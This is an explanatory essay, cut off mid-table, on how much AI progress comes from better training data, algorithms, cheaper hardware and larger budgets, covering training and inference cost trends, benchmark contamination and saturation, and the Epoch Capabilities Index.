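OpenAI built GPT-2's training text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. OpenWebText, a public imitation of that collection released in 2019, has about 9 billion tokens. By 2025 researchers were building public collections from scrapes of the whole web, using trained programs to pick out the best pages. Companies were also adding text written by models and examples written by paid experts. These changes all count as software progress if they lower the compute needed for a given capability, but most of them are not algorithmic progress in the narrow sense.

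### From Reddit links to practice environments

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes between improving the quantity of data, its quality, and its coverage, which is the range of skills and knowledge in it. The Pile, an early successor to OpenWebText, mainly improved coverage by combining 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary debates. Later collections such as FineWeb-Edu and UltraFineWeb improve quality by filtering out most of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

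Early filters used hand-written rules, such as removing pages that repeat themselves. A trained filter learns what a good page looks like. Li, Fang and colleagues built one for *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compares training datasets, in three steps:

1. Collect about 200,000 examples of good text and as many ordinary web pages. The good examples were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply.
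2. Train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. It learns a list of numbers for each word and word pair, averages these over a page, and converts the average into a probability that the page belongs with the good examples.
3. Score every page in the scrape and keep the top tenth.

The classifier is simple enough to score trillions of words with little compute. The choice of good examples matters a great deal, because the filter is more likely to keep text that resembles them.

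Models also generate training text. This is a form of distillation when a stronger model generates text for a weaker one, but the generating model doesn't have to be stronger. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a 2025 method that finds pairs of related documents in the existing training text, trains a model to generate one from the other, and adds the model's output to the training text. Models with 3 and 6 billion parameters performed better when trained with this added text than with repeated copies of the originals. They achieved up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much unique text would have brought.

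Companies pay people to demonstrate skills that the web rarely shows step by step. OpenAI reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. Companies also buy practice environments, such as a working copy of a shopping website with a program that checks whether the model bought the right thing. The model attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. We could count this as a new algorithm or as a way of producing data, since the training method is useless without tasks whose results a program can check.

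### Patel and Han's experiment

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, published in September 2026 by the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, is the most direct attempt to separate the effect of better data from that of better model designs and training methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one published model recipe (a design with its training method and settings) and one public text collection. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the collections from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. Patel and Han then trained models on combinations of recipe and collection, with compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP.

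At each budget, Patel and Han tried several model sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on unseen text from the same collection. All the models divided text into tokens the same way. Patel and Han could not use loss to compare models trained on different collections, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain over the 2019 version.

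| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year (range of one standard deviation) | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.51× (1.45–1.57) | 12× |
| Model recipe | 1.24× (1.19–1.29) | 3.7× |
| Both | 1.57× (1.49–1.65) | About 15× |

The last figure, a combined gain of about 15, comes from compounding the yearly rate. It is much smaller than 12 × 3.7, or 44, so the two gains overlap. Counting the text first credits it with a factor of 12 and leaves 1.25 for the recipes, while counting the recipes first credits them with 3.7 and leaves about 4 for the text. Averaging the two orders on a logarithmic scale, as Shapley values do, gives the text roughly 70% of the credit.

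Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because adding an effect for the recipe to an effect for the text explained 88% of the variation in test scores across all 49 combinations. That result is about test scores at a single budget, so it doesn't mean that the savings in compute multiply.

The experiment also reveals little about some of the largest algorithmic gains. Its largest compute budget was about one two-hundredth of the rough estimate for GPT-2 and one two-millionth of the estimate for GPT-4, so it would miss most of the benefit of any scale-dependent innovation. The design excluded the two that Gundlach and colleagues identified, because every recipe already used a transformer and choosing the best model size for each combination removed any gain from the Chinchilla correction. Patel and Han also left out better ways of dividing text into tokens, and their runs used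 passages too short to show the benefit of handling long ones better.

They also argue that work on models was valuable mainly because it made larger training runs possible, rather than because it saved compute. Large runs used to fail when the numbers inside the network grew out of control or the chips ran out of memory. Much research went into preventing these failures, and it did not reduce the compute that small runs needed.

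Estimates of the gain from better data could be biased in either direction. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare for poor text. A large model can absorb both good and poor text. A developer who filters too strictly will run out of text and have to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than using more text of lower average quality.

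On the other hand, the compute budgets were so small that the comparison captured almost none of the benefit of the newer collections' larger size. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 FLOP is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, which is less than OpenWebText contains. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and training on that many tokens using only OpenWebText would take over 1,600 passes through it.

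Models trained on the Pile did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the Pile's patents and parliamentary debates help little with everyday multiple-choice questions. The 2025 collection might likewise have looked less impressive on different tests. One newer recipe, NeoX, did worse than GPT-2's at the largest budget even though its loss was lower, which suggests noise in the test scores. Patel and Han tuned only the learning rate carefully, and they expect the true uncertainty about the recipes to be larger than their stated ranges.

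The finding that training text mattered more than recipes is convincing for small transformers on this kind of test. The combined rate of 1.57 times a year is about half the threefold rate Epoch AI cites for pretraining. We can't tell from the experiment whether the difference comes from scale, the choice of tests or errors in the older estimate.

### Larger models and an argument from experience

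In *DataComp-LM*, Li and colleagues tested larger models, keeping the model recipe fixed and changing only the text, so differences in score come from the data. Their best collection, made with the trained filter, produced a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 64% on MMLU. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter version scored 66% with 6.6 times as much compute. This comparison somewhat overstates the filter's benefit, because Meta trained its model far beyond the most compute-efficient point.

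Gundlach and colleagues cite a claimed tenfold efficiency gain for this collection, but note that most older web collections in the study were within a factor of three of one another at compute budgets of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. These figures can both be right because the first describes the best new collection and the second describes the spread among older ones. The budgets were far smaller than GPT-4's but up to 1,000 times Patel and Han's, so gains from better text are not limited to tiny models.

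In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that few new algorithms of the preceding years had made a large difference, whereas training text had changed completely. The main example compares two families of open models, Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 and Alibaba's Qwen3 from 2025. Their designs are nearly the same, but Qwen3 is far better at mathematics, programming and exam questions. Millidge credits text written or selected to teach those skills. As evidence of how much money is involved, Millidge notes that the data companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion.

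But Qwen3 was also trained on much more text, about 36 trillion tokens compared with Llama 2's 2 trillion. For models of equal size, that means 18 times the training compute, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality. Millidge admitted to relying on experience rather than detailed evidence, and proposed settling the question by training old and new recipes on old and new text. Patel and Han's experiment is close to that proposal, and its result agrees with Millidge's prediction.

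Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* presents the argument as persuasive, especially about distillation and model-written text, but leaves open whether better data can account for the size of the efficiency gain. Some of the studies that found very fast software progress had tried to exclude models trained in these ways.

### What distillation shows

Patel sees further evidence in how quickly competitors catch up. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights have been only about four months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's combined benchmark measure. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel explains that anyone can collect a public model's answers and train on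 them, but its training settings and design details stay secret. He argues that catching up would be harder if those secrets drove most of the progress.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. A company that trains on a leader's answers copies the leader's ability, whatever produced it, so distillation would work just as well if the ability came from a better algorithm. Competitors can also learn algorithms from published papers or by hiring people who know them.

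The true gap may also be wider than four months. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. An April 2026 White House memorandum similarly said that models distilled without permission match the originals only on select benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer always true, and gives the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

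### Loss hides better data, and test scores can exaggerate it

Estimates of the gain from data depend heavily on what researchers measure. Suppose one model is trained on textbooks and another on random web pages. The first may answer science questions better but have a higher loss on forum posts, because it has seen few of them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly argues that better data should improve results on benchmarks and in applications, but not necessarily perplexity.

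Ho and colleagues measured perplexity on newspaper and Wikipedia text, and Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on web text. Better training data lowers these measures mainly if it resembles the text used for scoring, so data that makes a model much better at answering questions could barely lower them. We therefore can't use Patel and Han's 12-fold gain, which comes from test scores, to explain the gap between Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360-fold total and Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold total.

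Test scores have the opposite problem, because training text can prepare a model for the specific test. Millidge compares newer models to a child drilled for an exam since birth. That child will score much higher than an equally gifted child who has never seen an exam, but may be worse at everything the exam doesn't cover. The filter in *DataComp-LM* could have a mild effect like this, because the examples of good text it learned from were mostly clear answers to questions.

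In the extreme case, the training data contains the test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for this in four models that had only been pretrained. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test question as leaked only if it wasn't in the prompt and the model wrote it out in full, with its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and in one case reproduced a spelling mistake.

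The researchers then recalculated each model's average score on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong:

| Model | Original average | Leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. The correction is too harsh on leaked questions that a model might have solved anyway, but it can also miss leaks that the model didn't write out. The last two models' scores fell only slightly, which shows that a model can score high without leaked questions.

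A model can also be fitted too closely to a test without memorising its questions. The same researchers ran two coding agents on 89 familiar programming tasks and on slightly changed versions of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop could be because the changed tasks were harder.

Leaks may be a problem for Patel and Han too. One of their ten tests is OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and ERNIE reproduced 85% of it. Copies of such questions had years to spread online before a 2025 web scrape, but much less time before OpenWebText was collected. But a model with a few hundred million parameters that is trained on a page once or twice will memorize little of it word for word, so leaks probably explain only a small part of the 12-fold gain.

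One remedy is to train all models on the same examples of a task before testing them, which removes the advantage of models that had already been trained on it. However, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that on reasoning tasks the results then depend heavily on which training examples the researchers choose.

### Learning from fewer examples

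Better data can raise a model's scores without making it any better at learning. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel claims that over the last few years developers have greatly widened and improved the training data but have barely improved sample efficiency, which is how much data a model needs to learn something. Dorner measured the same quantity for game-playing programs.

Patel and Han's own results allow a rough check. When developers choose the best model size for each compute budget, the number of training tokens grows with about the square root of compute. A 3.7-fold saving in compute from better recipes therefore cuts the tokens needed for the same score by a factor of about 1.9. Needing nearly half as much data after six years is a real improvement, but it is tiny compared with the gap between how much data models and people need.

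A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million words by adulthood. Patel estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, about 50,000 to more than a million times as much. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data to train their self-driving systems, even counting the teenager's 16 years of everyday physical experience.

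Patel considers explanations for the gap other than the learning method, including that evolution has already trained the human brain and that people also learn from sight and sound. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. Evolution could therefore have supplied good settings and goals for learning, but not the learned values themselves. People who are born blind or deaf receive far less data from sight or sound, yet they are as intelligent as anyone else.

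The third explanation is size, since larger models learn more from each token and the brain has 100 trillion or more connections. Patel answers with the Chinchilla formula, in which limited size and limited data add separately to the loss. For a model trained with the most efficient balance of the two, making it infinitely large would reduce the data needed for the same loss by a factor of

**(1 + β/α)^(1/β)**

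This is about 8.5 with the original constants and 7 with the corrected ones, so size could explain very little of a gap of 50,000.

That calculation doesn't fit most current models, because developers train them on far more text than the efficient balance requires. With the corrected constants, an infinitely large model could match the predicted loss of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with about 90 billion training tokens instead of 15 trillion, or about 170 times fewer. If the formula holds so far outside the range where anyone has tested it, size could matter much more than Patel allows, but it would still leave most of the gap unexplained.

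*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that much of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, which ignore what people already know. A teenager who starts driving has spent 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. Prior knowledge also explains much of why people learn new video games so fast. In a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, people finished a simple game in less than two minutes, but they needed more than 20 minutes when the researchers disguised its objects so that, for example, a ladder no longer looked like a ladder.

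Trained language models can also pick up a new notation from one example in the prompt. By this measure, learning from few examples has improved a lot since 2019, when developers usually needed thousands of labelled examples to adapt a model to a new task. According to the essay, programs can also get more from limited experience if they learn to predict their surroundings and then practise inside those predictions. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program that works this way, played each of a set of Atari games for two hours and on average beat the human benchmark, though it still did badly on games that need long exploration. Such methods need less data because they use more compute on each piece of it.

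In the essay's comments, Steven Byrnes accepts that comparing 30 hours of driving lessons with all of a self-driving system's data is unfair. He suggests a fairer test, in which a program gets the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience from games, videos and books, then 30 hours of driving practice. Byrnes argues that no existing algorithm would learn to drive this way, because if one could, companies would already have taken that much easier route. The author agrees that some ideas are missing, but adds that the resulting model might also be too large for a car's computer. The author gives about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied driving.

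## What computing power, training runs and model use have cost

Better algorithms and better data reduce the amount of computing a result requires. The total cost also depends on the price of computing and how much of it people buy. Since 2000 the price of a FLOP has fallen enormously, and since 2021 so has the price of using a language model of a given ability, but the largest training runs have become more expensive.

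### What a dollar of computing buys

In 2000 researchers trained a neural network on a cluster of 196 Pentium III processors that had cost $150,913. According to *92c/MFlops/s, Ultra-Large-Scale Neural-Network Training on a PIII Cluster*, a paper from 2000 that went online in 2019, the cluster averaged 163.3 billion FLOP per second. That is about 1.1 million FLOP per second for each dollar spent. The longest run took 3.1 × 10^16 FLOP, about a sixteenth of AlexNet's training compute.

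Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought the equivalent of about 88 billion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, roughly 80,000 times as many as a dollar bought 25 years earlier. This overstates the gain, because it uses the newer chips' peak speed and leaves out the rest of the server. If training reaches a third of peak speed, as OpenAI assumed for AlexNet, the gain is about 27,000-fold, or 1.5 times a year. The total could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but over 25 years that would change the yearly rate by only about 3%.

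Larger datasets give similar rates. Epoch AI collected the prices and speeds of 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied 102 datacentre processors from Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* Epoch AI's most recent estimate covers 24 chips from several companies and gives more weight to those buyers spent more on.

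| Chips | Period | Gain in speed per dollar, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors of all kinds | 2006–2021 | 1.32× |
| Graphics processors typical of machine learning | 2006–2021 | 1.40× |
| Nvidia datacentre processors, 32-bit numbers | 2007–2025 | 1.31× |
| Nvidia datacentre processors, 16-bit numbers | 2007–2025 | 1.41× |
| AI chips sold, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 1.49× (90% interval 1.36–1.66) |

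The last rate is adjusted for inflation. Without the adjustment it is 1.45, close to the 16-bit rate for Nvidia's processors. The rate also covers only three years, and progress was uneven. Speed per dollar rose by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Much of the gain came from making the chips more specialised. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that only multiply small tables of numbers and add up the results, which is most of the computation in a neural network. The first version did 64 multiplications and additions per clock cycle. Chips also became faster by using less precise numbers. A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit one and less circuitry to process, and neural networks usually work well despite the rounding. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* puts the combined gain from switching to 16-bit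 tensor cores at about tenfold.

Such gains can't continue indefinitely, since a number needs at least one bit. They can also distort comparisons. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, compares the speed of new chips on 4-bit numbers with that of older chips on 16-bit numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that this nearly doubles the apparent growth rate. Epoch AI's latest estimate avoids most of the problem by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it processes, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long is rated the same.

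Individual chips improved faster than these rates suggest, but they also became more expensive. The speed of Nvidia's best datacentre chip on 16-bit numbers grew by 69% a year between 2007 and 2025, while its launch price grew by 23% a year and its power consumption rose from 171 to 1,100 watts. The rate at which a dollar's worth of hardware can move data to and from memory grew much more slowly, by about 8% a year across all the datacentre chips. Processors therefore spend more of their time waiting for data, and their actual speed falls further below their peak speed.

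Google and Amazon design their own AI chips. Google's TPU v6e provides about 5.9 times as much computing power per dollar as Nvidia's H100 at its 2025 price, and Amazon's Trainium2 provides about 4.4 times as much. Nvidia's newer GB300 provides 2.3 times as much. But Epoch AI based this comparison on what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include a large profit, so an outside customer would see a smaller difference.

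### Cheaper hardware or larger budgets

These rates indicate how much of the growth in training compute came from cheaper hardware and how much from larger budgets. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The table combines this estimate with the earlier growth rates and assumes that speed per dollar grew by a factor of 1.4 every year.

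| Period | Growth in training compute per year | Growth left after cheaper hardware | Hardware's share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 1.5× | 1.07× | 83% |
| 2010–2022 | 4.3× | 3.1× | 23% |
| Since 2020 | 5× | 3.6× | 21% |

Before 2010, researchers could keep up with the growth in training compute by spending about the same amount on newer machines. Since then, most of the growth has come from spending more. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Cheaper hardware explains only about a factor of 7, and higher spending accounts for the remaining factor of around 1,400.

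Hardware's share before 2010 is uncertain. It would be 65% if speed per dollar rose by a factor of 1.3 a year, and 100% if it rose by a factor of 1.5. The same range gives only 16% to 25% for the years since 2020, so the conclusion that budgets mattered more is much better supported for that period. It is also consistent with Epoch AI's separate estimate that training costs have risen by a factor of 3.5 a year.

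The table leaves out the switch from ordinary processors to graphics cards, because the trend it uses compares only graphics cards. If the switch brought a one-time tenfold gain per dollar after 2010, hardware's share for 2010–2022 would rise from 23% to about 36%. Higher spending doesn't explain all the remaining growth, since engineers also found ways to keep chips busier.

### The largest training runs

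AlexNet's final training run cost about $15 at most. It used two graphics cards, which sold for about $500 each, for five and a half days. With the cards' price spread over three years of use, that time comes to about $5, and the electricity would have cost less than $10. The eight months the team spent trying out tricks and settings were worth far more.

Epoch AI uses a similar method for frontier models, charging each run for the share of the chips' useful life it uses, plus electricity. GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million by this method. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* gives $100 million for training GPT-4. Both figures could be right, because people use "the cost of training" to mean anything from one run's share of the chips to the whole project.

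Epoch AI also estimated the cost of whole projects, including staff and the computing used for experiments. Hardware made up 47% to 67% of the development cost of the models it examined, research staff 29% to 49%, and energy 2% to 6%. The cost of a final training run is therefore a poor guide to what a new competitor would have to spend.

By July 2026 the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database had cost hundreds of millions of dollars in hardware and energy alone, a roughly tenfold increase since GPT-4 according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. Developing a leading model costs even more, and Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes it as a multi-billion-dollar undertaking. Companies also pay for the computing used to serve their customers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* finds that Anthropic's overall spending on computing is growing fourfold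 a year.

Estimates of how fast training costs have grown differ. Epoch AI's detailed study found growth of 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1, while its 2026 dashboard gives 3.5. A tenfold rise in the three years and four months after GPT-4 works out to only about 2 times a year, whereas growth of 3.5 times a year would have produced a rise of about 65-fold.

Some of the gap may come from comparing a trend across several leading models with the single most expensive run. Companies have also become more secretive, so the database could be missing expensive runs, and its estimates for the others could be wrong. Costs have clearly risen, but nobody outside the companies knows precisely how fast they have risen recently. Epoch AI's earlier forecast of a billion-dollar run by 2027 is still plausible under the slower trends.

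### Training GPT-2 again for $73

The largest training runs became more expensive, but repeating an old one became much cheaper. Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), calculates that training nanochat cost 600 times less than training GPT-2 had seven years earlier, which means the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Both models were scored on the same 22 tests.

Two intermediate results help explain the fall. Karpathy had already reproduced GPT-2 for $672 in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, reports that an October 2025 version of nanochat slightly outperformed GPT-2 after about 12 hours of training.

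| Training run | Machine | Hours | Price per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | 32 TPU v3 chips | 168 | $256 | $43,000 |
| Reproduction, 2024 | 8 H100 chips | 24 | $28 | $672 |
| Nanochat, October 2025 | 8 H100 chips | 12 | $24 | $288 |
| Nanochat, January 2026 | 8 H100 chips | 3 | $24 | $73 |

Training time fell from 24 hours to 3 across the last three runs, over about a year and a half. All three used the same kind of machine, so the eightfold gain must have come from better algorithms, better data and fuller use of the chips. The eightfold figure is approximate because the runs may not have had to pass exactly the same tests. Apidog, a software company, reports a later nanochat record of under two hours, costing about $48.

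The four causes that Byrnes suggested in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* have these shares on a logarithmic scale:

| Cause (Byrnes's guess) | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Software better fitted to the chips | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |
| Together | 600 | 100% |

The hardware factor is Epoch AI's older rate of 30% a year, compounded over seven years. If the rate were 41% a year, as it is for Nvidia's datacentre chips on 16-bit numbers, the hardware factor would be 11, leaving a factor of about 55 instead of 100 for everything else.

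We can check part of the guess by estimating the compute directly. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. If nanochat's eight chips ran at half that speed, training took about 4.4 × 10^19 FLOP. The rough estimate for GPT-2 is 2 × 10^21, about 45 times as much, so cheaper FLOP would account for the remaining factor of 13 in the fall in cost. In Byrnes's split, algorithms and data together cut the compute by a factor of 40, while hardware and fuller use of the chips cut the cost per FLOP by a factor of 15.

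The agreement is close, but GPT-2's compute and the speed of nanochat's chips are both guesses. The check also can't separate the contribution of algorithms from that of data. Patel and Han's experiment supports Byrnes's view that data contributed more, although their rate for the two combined, 1.57 times a year, would reduce the compute only about 24-fold in seven years.

### The price of using a model of a given ability

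Companies usually charge for language models by the token. To measure how the price of a fixed level of ability has fallen, Epoch AI took an older model's score on a benchmark and tracked the price of the cheapest model that matched it. The study covered six benchmarks, including MMLU, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions.

| Ability to match | Price per million tokens at the start | Price at the end | Fitted fall per year |
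|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval | $3.25 (June 2023) | $0.12 (December 2024) | 9× |
| GPT-3 on MMLU | $60 (November 2021) | $0.07 (October 2024) | About 12× |
| GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond | $37.50 (March 2023) | $0.12 (December 2024) | 40× |
| GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond | $7.50 (May 2024) | $0.12 (December 2024) | About 900× |

The often-quoted 900-fold yearly fall in price is based on four models over seven months. The price fell about 60-fold in that time, and the yearly figure assumes it would have kept falling at the same pace. Epoch AI itself doubted that the fastest falls would last.

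A price per token also doesn't reflect how many tokens a model needs. Many newer models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so an answer can be expensive even if each token is cheap. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer. It then estimates how fast that cost fell between April 2024 and November 2025 for models of equal accuracy. The main estimates include only models that were cheaper or more accurate than anything before them.

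The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on AIME, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models fix problems in real software, the estimated fall was 4.7-fold a year. With only 13 data points, the 90% interval for that estimate ran from 0.7 to 32, so the cost may have risen.

To explain why costs fell, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies compete to sell access to the same open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. If prices for all models fall faster than prices for open ones, the difference probably reflects shrinking profits. Dividing the rate at which open-model prices fell by the rate at which hardware improved gives an estimate of the gain in efficiency.

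| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Greater efficiency (90% interval) | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| Total fall in price | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The hardware factor contains a small mistake. Epoch AI had found that a dollar buys 30% more performance each year, a factor of 1.30, but Gundlach and colleagues treated this as a 30% fall in cost, a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. Correcting the mistake raises the efficiency factor to about 3.5 or 3.6, while using Epoch AI's latest hardware rate of 1.49 gives 3.1, so the result stays near 3 either way.

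The choice of models matters much more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model, they found no improvement in efficiency on GPQA Diamond (a factor of 0.85, with an interval of 0.4 to 1.7). They suggest that developers of the other models had different goals, such as speed. The threefold rate therefore applies to the models that offered the best value, not to a typical open model.

Prices also fell much faster for difficult tasks. The price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 31-fold a year among the highest-scoring models and 1.7-fold among the lowest-scoring. A new level of ability usually appears first in a large, expensive model, and developers can then train smaller models to match it.

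Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason for the threefold gain. A developer can also make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, using 10 to 100 times as much training compute can reduce inference compute about tenfold. These savings benefit customers but are not evidence that training has become more efficient.

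Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, which means they fell 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. These rates are far lower than those for a fixed level of capability because they track a class of product, and an economy model of 2026 can do much more than one of 2023.

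Newer models can also save money by using fewer tokens. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarises an Epoch AI comparison on university-level mathematics problems. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of them, and in December GPT-5.2 did as well with 5 million. The customer's cost falls by less than the token count if the newer model has a higher price per token.

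### Why the best answers cost more

While the cost of matching an old score was falling, the cost of setting a new record rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate. Both can happen because the total bill is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. In their example, the price of inference falls tenfold, but slightly better answers require 100 times as much inference, so the bill for the best answers rises tenfold. In an extreme case from late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning.

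Buyers who can wait pay much less for similar performance. On AIME, a model that cost $0.10 to test could do about as well as a model from three months earlier that cost $1.00 to test.

Rising costs also mean that record scores can exaggerate progress for anyone with a fixed budget. Among the best-value models on GPQA Diamond, the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) grew about 3.7-fold a year. With the cost of the test held constant, they grew about 2-fold a year, so roughly half of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, was associated with higher spending. The gap between the two rates was smaller on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. It disappeared when Gundlach and colleagues looked only at the models that had set GPQA Diamond records, but there were only seven of those.

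## Measuring progress after single benchmarks were exhausted

Researchers can track prices or record scores over several years only on a benchmark where models still score differently. Few language benchmarks have stayed that way for long, so researchers have built measures that combine many tests or that rate models against the time a person needs for a task.

### From GLUE to FrontierMath

The table gives an early and a later score for four well-known language benchmarks.

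| Benchmark | Content | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | Nine language tasks | 80.5 (BERT, 2018) | 88.4 (XLNet, 2019) |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 43.9% (GPT-3, 2020) | 86.4% (GPT-4, 2023) |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions | About 39% (GPT-4, 2023) | About 92% (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) |
| FrontierMath, three easier tiers | Very hard mathematics problems | Under 2% (best models, 2024) | About 40% (GPT-5.2, December 2025) |

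XLNet's GLUE score was already above the human estimate of 87.1. By the end of 2025, only FrontierMath had much room for improvement. Its score in the table predates the models that proved open conjectures in 2026, so it is a poor guide to scores late that year. Developers had also moved on to other tests. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi lists nine benchmarks from OpenAI's charts for the November 2026 launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, and none of these four is among them.

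A benchmark score near 100% gives only a lower limit on a model's ability. The best MMLU score rose by more than 42 points between GPT-3 and GPT-4. It could rise by at most 13.6 more over the next three years, so a chart of MMLU scores would show a slowdown whether or not there was one. The highest score a model can get by answering correctly is often below 100%, because some answers in the key are wrong.

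Scores near zero also hide differences between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that OpenAI's first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was far more capable. When a later model scores 10%, progress appears to jump suddenly after years of standstill. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the floor is 25%, the score expected from guessing.

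### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Each benchmark is informative only while models score somewhere in the middle, but different benchmarks are informative at different times. The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure, joins them into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Epoch AI wrote with researchers from Google DeepMind in December 2025, sets out the method. It predicts each score as

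**score = σ(α(C − D))**

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. As in the ImageNet formula, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A benchmark whose questions are about equally hard has a large α, because a model that can answer one can soon answer most of them.

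The researchers collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with scores on three or fewer. There were 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark, so four fifths of the scores were missing. A program then searched for the values of C, D and α that best fit the known scores. The researchers did not give it release dates or training compute.

An example with made-up scores shows how the method can compare two models that never took the same test. Suppose the easy test has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

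| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | – | 0 |
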